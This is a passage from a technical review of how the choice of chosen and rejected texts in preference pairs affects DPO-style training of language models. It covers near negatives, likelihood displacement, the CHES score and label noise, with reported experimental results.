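CLAIR with APO-zero produced the largest gain in the experiment, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test itself to pick the best of 18 checkpoints. The mean gain over all checkpoints was 2.93 points on the June version of the test and 4.39 on the August version, compared with 0.02 and 2.19 for the on-policy data with the same loss. The June version has 988 questions, so chance alone gives a single score a standard error of about 1.6 points. About half of the 7.65-point gain came from one component, TriviaQA, where the score rose from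 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge and the second-largest component, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

CLAIR's lead over the on-policy data also depended on the loss. With DPO, CLAIR's best gain in June was 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for the on-policy pairs, and in August the two were almost level. Judged by the best checkpoint, CLAIR beat the on-policy data only with APO-zero. For a developer who uses DPO, this experiment gives no reason to prefer minimal revisions over judged samples.

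### What the Stronger Preferred control isolates

CLAIR might have worked simply because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen texts. The Stronger Preferred dataset tests this explanation. GPT-4-turbo again supplies the chosen text and Llama the rejected one, but GPT-4-turbo writes its answer from scratch instead of revising Llama's. If a strong author were enough, the two datasets should have produced similar results.

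With DPO, the best checkpoint trained on Stronger Preferred scored 5.00 points below the untrained model on the June version of the test and 3.10 points below it on the August version. CLAIR did better than Stronger Preferred in seven of the eight comparisons across four preference losses and both versions of the test. The exception was APO-down on the August version.

GPT-4-turbo's answers did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's. Fine-tuning on the same answers alone raised the August score by up to 5.05 points, more than fine-tuning on CLAIR's revisions did, so poor quality in the chosen texts can't explain the damage. The usual training curves didn't show the damage either. On 100 held-out pairs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts changed in much the same way for both datasets, although the resulting models performed very differently.

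D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference to the closeness of the pairs. But an answer written from scratch also has GPT-4-turbo's habits of style and organisation, and Stronger Preferred puts those habits on the chosen side of every pair. This is the mean bias described earlier, which can arise from a small difference if it is consistent. DPO on the off-policy data raised the score by up to 1.10 points in June and 4.30 in August, even though the texts in those pairs have even less in common, by Jaccard similarity, than those in Stronger Preferred. Models other than Llama wrote both texts in each off-policy pair and a judge picked the better one, so no single model always wrote the chosen text. The comparison isn't decisive, because the off-policy texts are the closer ones by edit distance, but it suggests that a consistent irrelevant difference does more harm than distance itself.

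In the control, both datasets also reject Llama's answers and differ in the chosen text. The experiment therefore shows that the contrast matters, but not what would happen if a developer kept the chosen text and made the rejected text more similar to it.

The researchers' other benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, was less favourable to CLAIR. This benchmark uses a language model to compare answers with a baseline model's, and adjusts the result for length. The on-policy data raised the score by up to 7.63 points (with APO-down) and CLAIR by up to 5.08 (with APO-zero). With DPO, the gains were 4.98 for the on-policy data and 2.65 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give MixEval-Hard more weight because its questions have known answers and because they could afford to run it on every checkpoint.

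Training on CLAIR with DPO also made answers 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for the on-policy data. Evidently, the model could still learn to write longer answers from minimally revised pairs. With APO-zero, however, the increases were similar, at 520 characters for CLAIR and 484 for the on-policy data.

### Near negatives from a model's own mistakes

Mathematics suits near negatives because a solution can be right for many steps and then fail at one. Rao and colleagues use this in their method, PACE. The model attempts each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, the model receives one of them along with the correct answer, and has to find where the reasoning went wrong and write a corrected version. The correction becomes the chosen text and the failed attempt becomes the rejected text.

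A model given the answer can generate steps that only seem to lead to it. To catch this, PACE removes the final answer from the correction and has the model finish the solution from the remaining steps. It keeps the pair only if the model reaches the correct answer again.

Rao and colleagues compared PACE with DPO on sampled pairs, where the model attempts each problem up to 16 times and a correct attempt is paired with a randomly chosen incorrect one. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

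| Model | Before training | Pairs from 2 attempts | Pairs from 16 attempts | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE matched or nearly matched the scores from 16 attempts per problem, with about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. PACE's advantage over pairs from two attempts, which use no corrections, was less than 1 point for every model. For Llama it was 0.5 points, no larger than the standard deviation of either score.

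The pairs were close in meaning. Rao and colleagues used a sentence encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to compare the two solutions in each of 1,000 pairs, and found an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The sampled pairs had lower and more varied similarities. Unlike edit distance, this measure can be high for two solutions that have the same meaning but share few words.

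PACE tested closeness most directly by replacing the rejected texts with random negatives, which lowered Llama's average from 22.2 to 19.8. The model had reached 21.7 without any corrected pairs, so a badly matched rejected text can be worse than no extra pair. Rao and colleagues, however, credit the original negatives with being both hard (close to the correction) and on-policy (errors the model really makes). The experiment removed both properties at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing closeness.

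A developer can find negatives by searching a large pool of solutions for ones that are nearly right, instead of correcting failures. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) selected roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. Their program scores each solution for six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer, and combines these scores into one for wrongness. It discards hopeless solutions and looks for negatives with a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in structure or logic.

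In their example, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8.00 instead of $9.20. It also calculates the discount per notebook, while the chosen solution calculates it on the total. Both ways of calculating the discount are correct, so even this near-identical pair differs in a way unrelated to the error.

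Lu and colleagues compared these pairs with random ones, in which only the final answer decided which solution to prefer. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on each kind of pair and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH. Models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher in all six comparisons. On MATH, training on the random pairs lowered every version's score by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

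This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness either. The program also screened the chosen solutions, while the random pairs could include solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues blame this noise for the losses on MATH. They also weighted the selected pairs unequally, which partly works against their selection, because they look for errors the model makes with high confidence but give more weight to solutions in which it has low confidence.

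Weighting rejected responses in the loss can have a similar effect to selecting them. *Hard Preference Sampling* (2025) starts with several rejected responses to each prompt and gives more weight to the hard ones, meaning those with high reward scores. In tests on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, the method produced larger reward margins than existing losses, with similar average rewards. These hard responses are close to the preferred response in estimated quality, but their wording may be quite different. The tests also compared complete training methods, so they can't isolate the effect of similar wording.

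### Near negatives made by editing

Editing gives the developer the most control over the contrast. In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how two drugs interact. The model writes a few steps of reasoning and a structured answer with the type of interaction, a subtype and which drug acts on the other. The researchers looked for errors that the model kept making after supervised fine-tuning, then inserted such errors into the answers of correct outputs, keeping the reasoning byte-for-byte identical.

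In one pair, both texts explain that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. The chosen text correctly labels this as a change in metabolism, while the rejected text labels it as a general risk of adverse effects. The model cannot use style or length of reasoning to tell the two apart. The negatives also copy the model's own recurring errors, whereas many artificial mistakes are ones the model might never make.

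Riyazat and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a combined score for precision and recall over the seven types of interaction. On their validation data, macro-F1 rose from 0.651 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.727 with DPO, and to 0.797 when they also weighted each pair by a reward model's margin. Not all of this gain came from the edited negatives, since the training data also included pairs that rewarded consistent answers when the order of the drugs changed.

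Removing one kind of edited negative at a time gives more specific evidence. Without the negatives that named the wrong type of interaction, macro-F1 fell to 0.748, the largest drop. Without those that reversed which drug acts on which, it fell only to 0.785, but the share of drug pairs for which the model gave matching predictions in both orders fell from 0.892 to 0.842, more than after any other removal. Each kind of edit mainly affected the ability it targeted, as the argument for near negatives predicts. The ablations didn't replace the removed negatives with distant ones, so they don't show that distant negatives would have taught the same distinctions less well.

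The results were weaker on held-out drug pairs, where the finished model's macro-F1 was 0.533 even on the easiest of three test sets. The paper gives 0.527 as the score of a pre-DPO checkpoint in one table but as the DPO model's score in the text, so it is unclear how much of the validation gain carried over. The model's answer also didn't match its reasoning in 34% to 56% of cases, although every edited pair rewarded the answer that did.

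Another model can do the editing when the outputs are too varied for simple rules. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, used GPT-4o to build a dataset of medical tasks and outputs. They kept about 130,000 of the best examples for DPO and asked GPT-4o to write a "marginally wrong" version of each output as the rejected text. Because GPT-4o wrote both texts in each pair, the dataset avoids the consistent difference in authorship that Stronger Preferred has.

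The gain from DPO was small. Corbeil and colleagues tested two 3.8-billion-parameter models on 12 clinical datasets after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. The average score of MediPhi, their medical model, rose from 43.0 to 43.4, while that of the general-purpose Phi-3.5 mini stayed at 42.2. This comparison can't separate the effect of the near negatives from that of a second round of training. The gain may have been small because the errors GPT-4o invented were not the ones these models tended to make.

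## The case against near-identical negatives

Critics of near-identical negatives argue that likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen text less likely, is worst when the chosen and rejected texts are alike, because training against the rejected text then also works against much of the chosen one. Displacement can occur even if every label is right. A separate objection is that judges mislabel pairs more often when the two texts are almost equally good, and wrong labels do harm under losses other than DPO's too.

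### Shared words before and after the difference

Suppose the chosen text is "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday" and the rejected text has "agrees" instead of "agreed". If every word is one token, the difference between their log-probabilities is

```
  log P(The | x)                       − log P(The | x)                      = 0
+ log P(committee | x, The)            − log P(committee | x, The)           = 0
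+ log P(agreed | x, The committee)     − log P(agrees | x, The committee)
+ log P(to | x, The committee agreed)  − log P(to | x, The committee agrees)
+ four more such differences, for "the", "plan", "on" and "Monday"
```

where x is the prompt. The shared opening cancels here and in the reference model's terms, as it did in the earlier pair with "in Monday". The five words after the verb do not cancel, because the model predicts each of them from a different opening. DPO therefore pushes the probability of "Monday" up after "agreed" and down after "agrees".

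These two pushes interfere because a neural network makes both predictions with the same parameters and the openings are almost identical. The more confidently the model already predicts a word, the weaker the push on it. If the probability of "Monday" is 0.9 after "agreed" and 0.8 after "agrees", the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. To the extent that the two predictions move together, "Monday" becomes less likely after both verbs.

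Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyze this for two texts that differ in one token. They use a simplified model and assume, as in the example, that it predicts the shared ending more confidently after the chosen token than after the rejected one. To a first approximation, one DPO step leaves the probability of the shared opening unchanged, raises that of the chosen token and lowers that of every shared token after it. The chosen text therefore loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

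The loss per word can be small. If the model gives "agreed" a probability of 0.5 and "agrees" 0.3, then under the same approximation the log-probability of "agreed" rises by 0.8 units while that of "Monday" falls by at most 0.02, so it would take at least 40 such words to cancel the gain. But the gain shrinks as the probability of "agreed" approaches 1, and the small losses can continue.

The same trade-off applies to any pair. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen text's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected text's. After one small DPO step,

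```
change in log π(chosen)    ∝   g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻
change in log π(rejected)  ∝   g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻
```

If the two gradients are orthogonal, g⁺·g⁻ is zero, so the log-probability of the chosen text rises and that of the rejected text falls. Shared words tend to make g⁺·g⁻ larger. If it exceeds g⁺·g⁺, both log-probabilities fall, and if it exceeds g⁻·g⁻ instead, both rise. On a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that both tended to fall for Llama-3 8B and to rise for Mistral 7B.

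The researchers also varied the shared ending directly, by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen text became more likely when the answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", but less likely when they were "Positive sentiment." and "Negative sentiment." Its probability fell further when both answers ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The theory predicts this order, but it also predicts that the probability falls only when g⁺·g⁻ exceeds g⁺·g⁺. In the researchers' measurements, g⁺·g⁻ never exceeded g⁺·g⁺ in the two cases where the probability fell. They suspect that the one-step approximation is too loose.

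The fall may also be uneven across tokens. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a significant part of displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

### Displacement with a single token

A shared ending can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen text can lose probability even when both texts are one token long. To predict a token, a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its output vector. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

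In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state is (1, 0), and the preference pair favors "No" over "Never". For simplicity, training changes only the hidden state and leaves the output vectors fixed. The log-probability of "No" minus that of "Never" is the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. That difference is (2, 0) − (2, 1) = (0, −1), so training moves the hidden state in the direction (0, −1). The table shows the result when the hidden state reaches (1, −1.5).

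| Token | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Never | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Yes | (0, −2) | 0 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.69 |

"No" is now 4.5 times as likely as "Never", and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". The vectors for "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, which might stand for disagreement, so it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. They differ only in the second coordinate, and "Yes" lies far along it.

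The probability of "No" first rises to 0.51 as "Never" becomes less likely. It begins to fall when "Yes" is half as likely as "Never", and drops below its starting value after the hidden state has moved about 0.8. A short training run might stop before then, but a long one could push the probability of "No" towards zero while the loss kept improving. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to do this to both texts in a pair.

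Suppose the pair prefers "No" to "Yes" instead. The hidden state moves in the direction (2, 2). By the time it reaches (2, 1), the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.27 and that of "Never" has risen to 0.73. "No" has lost almost as much probability as before, but to "Never", which has a similar meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign when the texts that gain probability are about as good as the chosen text, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

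In this example, displacement occurs only if training can change the hidden state. If training changed only the output vectors, the score of "No" would rise, the score of "Never" would fall and the score of "Yes" would stay the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can't lose probability in that case. Yuan and colleagues predict that the chosen token's probability will rise because their analysis of single tokens also holds the hidden state fixed.

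### Tests on real models

Razin and colleagues tested three language models on one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts and averaged the largest fall in the chosen token's probability.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
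|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

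When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to variants of the chosen token that differ only in capitalization or a leading space, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. The size of the loss did not follow the same pattern. Llama's "Yes" lost more probability when the rejected token was "No" than its "Sure" lost when the rejected token was "Yes". In these tests, similarity in meaning had a clearer effect on where the probability went than on how much the chosen token lost.

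Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on small models, on training with many pairs or on the initial fine-tuning. It occurred here with one pair and an 8-billion-parameter model, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the fine-tuning. But training on a single prompt is an extreme case. With a full dataset, other pairs may keep the chosen text's probability from falling or lower it further.

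### The CHES score

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how fast the chosen text's log-probability changes. To do this, they treat the hidden states as numbers that training can adjust directly. The formula includes the output vectors of the first tokens that differ, as in the example above, and adds the dot products between hidden states. Products between the chosen text's hidden states and the rejected text's mostly pull the chosen text down, and products among the chosen text's own hidden states mostly push it up. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Because most coefficients turned out to be positive in practice, the researchers set them all to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

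```
CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺
```

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen text, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected text. A higher score means a more similar pair and, in theory, more displacement. For example, if H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected text with H⁻ = (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1, while one with H⁻ = (0, 3) scores 3 − 10 = −7.

The score also depends on length. A rejected text twice as long as the first, with H⁻ = (6, 0), scores 18 − 10 = 8, although its hidden states point in the same direction. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a normalized version that uses each text's average hidden state instead of the sum.

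To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen texts fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict the fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that several research teams have attributed displacement to similar texts but measured similarity differently, so they may not all mean the same pairs.

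### A model that learned to refuse less

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen text. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better answer.

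DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. As in the "No" and "Never" example, training lowered the probability of the chosen refusals and raised the probability of compliant answers.

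Choosing at random between two answers of the same type gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause. Such pairs resemble the ties that Moya and colleagues recommend. In their log-linear model, a tie between two refusals would not change the tendency to refuse. In these neural networks, such pairs did change it, which suggests that a developer who adds ties should also check whether training changes the properties the tied texts share.

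The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores. Training on this small set raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen text did. Using less data could explain a smaller drop in the refusal rate, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers refused or both complied, since pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by discarding every pair whose answers are of the same type. This wouldn't require hidden states, but the developer would need to know which property of the answers matters. Filtering by CHES doesn't require that knowledge, although Razin and colleagues leave open whether it would help in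 general instruction following.

How much displacement matters depends on how many good answers a prompt has. A request for travel advice has many, so probability lost by one may well go to another. Most answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, so Razin and colleagues expect almost any displacement there to be catastrophic, and they cite several reports of DPO lowering mathematics scores. But the near pairs that Rao and colleagues made from failed solutions raised mathematics scores, so such pairs do not always do this harm. A grammar corrector is closer to the mathematics case. Little harm is done if "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday" loses probability to the same sentence without "on", which is normal American usage, but the corrector gets worse if the probability goes to the uncorrected source.

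### Why similar quality leads to wrong labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels become less reliable as the difference in quality between the two texts shrinks. The version in *MixDPO* (2026) includes a constant that sets how sharply the judge responds to that difference. With the constant at 1, a judge picks the better text 95% of the time when the difference is 3, 73% when it is 1, and 50% when it is 0.

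At the start of training, a wrongly labelled pair cancels a correctly labelled one with the same contrast, so about 90% of the learning signal remains when 5% of the labels are wrong, and only 46% when 27% are wrong. Purely random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. Biased errors are more harmful because the model then learns the judge's taste, as in the earlier example of formal texts.

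In this model, the risk of a wrong label depends only on the texts' quality, not their wording. The table compares four rejected texts with "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday".

| Rejected text | Wording | Quality | Risk of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee agreed to the plan in Monday" | Close | Clearly worse | Low |
| "The committee agreed to the plan Monday" | Close | About equal | High |
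| "On Monday everyone was happy with the decision" | Distant | Clearly worse | Low |
| "On Monday, the committee gave the plan its approval" | Distant | About equal | High |

*RE-PO* (2025) gives a real example of a doubtful label on two very different texts. In a topic-classification task, both answers begin with the correct category, 13. The rejected answer adds a short explanation and stops, while the chosen answer continues with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. A training method that estimates how reliable each label is gave this label only about a 0.04 probability of being correct.

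Label error is a weak objection to negatives made by editing, because a developer who changes "on" to "in" knows which text is worse without asking a judge. The objection is stronger when the developer instead picks the most similar answers from a set of samples, since those answers may not differ in quality.

### Label agreement in similar pairs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, tested whether pairs of similar answers have less reliable labels. They represented each answer by the average of its hidden states and measured similarity by the angle between these averages, which reflects meaning and topic more than exact wording. They then split each of Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets into a half with more similar pairs and a half with less similar pairs.

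GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs from each half and agreed with the original labels less often in the similar half than in the dissimilar one. Some of the disagreements are GPT-4's errors rather than errors in the original labels, since similar pairs must be hard for GPT-4 too. If two independent judges are each right 73% of the time, they agree on only 61% of pairs, compared with 91% if each is right 95% of the time. The result shows that similar pairs are more ambiguous, but not how many of the original labels were wrong.

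The researchers also trained three models with DPO on each half and on a random half. GPT-4 compared each model's answers from before and after DPO, and the table shows how often it preferred the answers from after DPO.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness: Phi-1.5 / Pythia 2.8B / Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness: Phi-1.5 / Pythia 2.8B / Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar half | 53% / 65% / 66% | 72% / 66% / 78% |
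| Random half | 54% / 64% / 67% | 71% / 71% / 76% |
| Least similar half | 55% / 69% / 72% | 76% / 72% / 80% |

The dissimilar pairs did best in all six columns, but never beat the similar ones by more than 6 points. With 100 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points. (The paper prints 0.0074, a tenth of what its own standard errors imply.) The consistent direction is therefore better evidence than any single difference.

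In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Reddit questions with three answers each and labelled the answers by their votes. They compared the most similar pair, the least similar pair, a random pair and a pair chosen to represent two clusters of answers. More distance was not always better, since the representative pairs, which are often not the least similar, gave the widest margins on test data for all three models. For Llama 2, the margin was 3.65, compared with 3.28 for the least similar pairs and 2.85 for the most similar.

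These experiments do not show that label error caused the weaker results, since similar pairs may also cause more displacement. Correcting the labels of the similar half and retraining on it would help separate the two explanations.

### A test of the quality gap

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, instead measured how close two answers are in quality. Their instructions contain several constraints, such as a word limit, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether an answer meets each one. The gap between two answers is the number of constraints that one meets and the other does not.

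A preference pair can be labelled correctly overall and still teach the model something wrong. If the chosen answer meets constraints A, B, C and D and the rejected one meets D, E and F, the pair also teaches the model to ignore E and F. When the researchers drew five answers to each prompt, only 63% of prompts yielded a pair in which the chosen answer was at least as good on every constraint. They therefore rewrote the instruction, reversing each constraint that the chosen answer failed, so that the answer met every constraint. For example, "fewer than 200 words" became "at least 200 words".

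To test the effect of the gap, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 such pairs. The first three columns of scores are from SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps following its initial instructions over a conversation. The last column is from Multi-IF, which has three turns of increasing difficulty.

| Gap in constraints | Constraints met | Instructions fully met | Consecutive turns fully met | Multi-IF, turns 1 / 2 / 3 |
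|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more (easy) | 83.2 | 69.9 | 44.1 | 76.5 / 68.8 / 61.3 |
| 2 (medium) | 82.9 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 75.5 / 67.3 / 59.8 |
| 1 (hard) | 80.9 | 67.7 | 41.7 | 75.1 / 66.6 / 59.4 |

Pairs with a gap of 1 did worst on every measure, but training on them still improved the model, which had met only 71.9% of the SysBench constraints beforehand. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger gaps are consistently better, but medium pairs slightly outperformed easy ones on two of the three SysBench measures. Most of the benefit on SysBench came from increasing the gap from 1 to 2.

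The researchers attribute this result to judging error, since one wrong verdict can erase a gap of 1 but not a gap of 3. But a pair with three differences also teaches three constraints, so the easy set contained more to learn from as well as more reliable labels. The experiment doesn't test the effect of similar wording. Two answers with a gap of 1 can be completely different texts, even when one fails only because it is 201 words long, one over the limit.

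### When the rejected summary is almost the chosen one

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, came closer to testing the effect of wording. They built pairs from a model's own summaries and, instead of using a judge, labelled each summary by how the model produced it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, six in this study, and usually ends with a more probable text than greedy decoding does. Sampling at a high temperature picks tokens almost at random and produces near-nonsense.

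The researchers used four combinations of these methods to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. AlignScore measures how faithful a summary is to the post, and ROUGE-L measures its overlap in wording with a human-written summary.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | High-temperature sample | 91.61 | 26.10 |
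| Greedy | High-temperature sample | 90.57 | 26.87 |
| High-temperature sample | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | 0.87 |

When the negatives were greedy summaries, the model collapsed, and its summaries shared almost no wording with the human ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that the texts in each pair were too similar. The ROUGE-L between beam-search and greedy summaries was 43, compared with 7 between beam-search summaries and high-temperature samples.

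Wrong labels are an unlikely cause of a collapse this severe. Before training, GPT-J's beam-search summaries scored 89.21 for faithfulness and its greedy ones 83.54, so the labels were correct on average. Even the third combination in the table, which completely reverses the sensible labels and prefers near-nonsense to good summaries, lowered AlignScore by less than 2 points. Displacement fits the result better, although the researchers did not report how the chosen summaries' probabilities changed.

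The greedy summary is also close to the text the model is most likely to write, so training against it penalizes the model's usual output as well as a near-copy of the chosen text. Replacing the greedy summary with a high-temperature sample avoids both problems and widens the small gap in quality between the chosen and rejected text. The negatives did not have to be nonsense. For Mistral-7B, Choi and colleagues used samples at an ordinary temperature, which were much more faithful than GPT-J's high-temperature samples, and AlignScore still rose from 87.85 to 92.12.

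## The case that the chosen text matters more than the rejected one

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen text matters most. They think a wide gap in quality between the two texts helps mostly because such pairs tend to have better chosen texts. They dispute that the choice of rejected text has a large effect, which the arguments for and against near negatives both assume.

### What DPO would learn from unlimited data

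Their theory starts from two distributions for each prompt: π_w, from which the chosen texts come, and π_l, from which the rejected texts come. Suppose every pair draws its two texts independently. For any two texts a and b, the pair that prefers a then occurs with frequency π_w(a)·π_l(b), and the pair that prefers b with frequency π_w(b)·π_l(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference matches these frequencies, which means

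```
β · [ change(a) − change(b) ] = log( π_w(a) / π_l(a) ) − log( π_w(b) / π_l(b) )
```

Since this holds for every a and b, the model that minimizes the loss is

```
π_DPO(y | x)  ∝  π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)
```

Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected distribution often matters less in practice than the chosen one, although both are equally prominent in this formula. Their reason is that a text that is rare among the chosen texts has a low ratio under many different rejected distributions. Suppose there are two kinds of bad answer, each making up 1% of the chosen texts. If one kind makes up 30% of the rejected texts and the other 10%, their ratios are 1/30 and 1/10. Swapping the 30% and 10% leaves both ratios far below 1, so the model avoids both kinds either way. If the rejected texts have the same distribution as the chosen ones, however, every ratio is 1 and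 the model learns nothing. Some difference is therefore necessary, but making the rejected texts even worse should add little.

They also conclude that the chosen texts limit how good the model can become. This holds if β is 1 and the rejected texts come from the reference model, because π_l and π_ref then cancel and the trained model reproduces π_w. But their experiments use a β of 0.1, which raises the ratio π_w/π_l to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model's answers are 20% good, 50% average and 30% poor, while the chosen texts are 30% good, 50% average and 20% poor. By the formula, the trained model writes good answers 30% of the time with β at 1 and 96% of the time with β at 0.1, so the theory allows a model to become much better than its chosen texts.

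The independence assumption also excludes pairs made by editing, in which one text is a copy of the other with a few changes, so the formula doesn't apply to many of the near negatives discussed so far. Under another of the paper's theorems, DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears in the data. This theorem assumes that the probability of each text can be adjusted separately. But a neural network generalizes, and the model in the headings experiment did so far beyond the texts it trained on.

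In one form of DPO, the chosen texts stay fixed while the model keeps writing new rejected texts as it trains. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero because the probabilities of all texts must add up to 1. If β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the rejected half of the training step cancels on average. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen texts, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a test on two datasets and five benchmarks, this form of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning never differed by more than 2 points, although DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons.

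### Experiments with graded answers

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt from several sources and ranked them by reward-model score. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, on different pairs of these answers. The results below are for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

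| Chosen | Rejected | Average reward, chosen | Average reward, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

Raising the chosen text's average reward by 4.0 increased the win rate by 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected text's average reward by 5.3 increased it by only 2.9 points. Per unit of reward, the chosen text had about five times the effect. The rejected text's effect was small but fairly regular. On this dataset, three of the five benchmarks improved at every step as the rejected texts got worse, although Pan and colleagues describe no steady trend.

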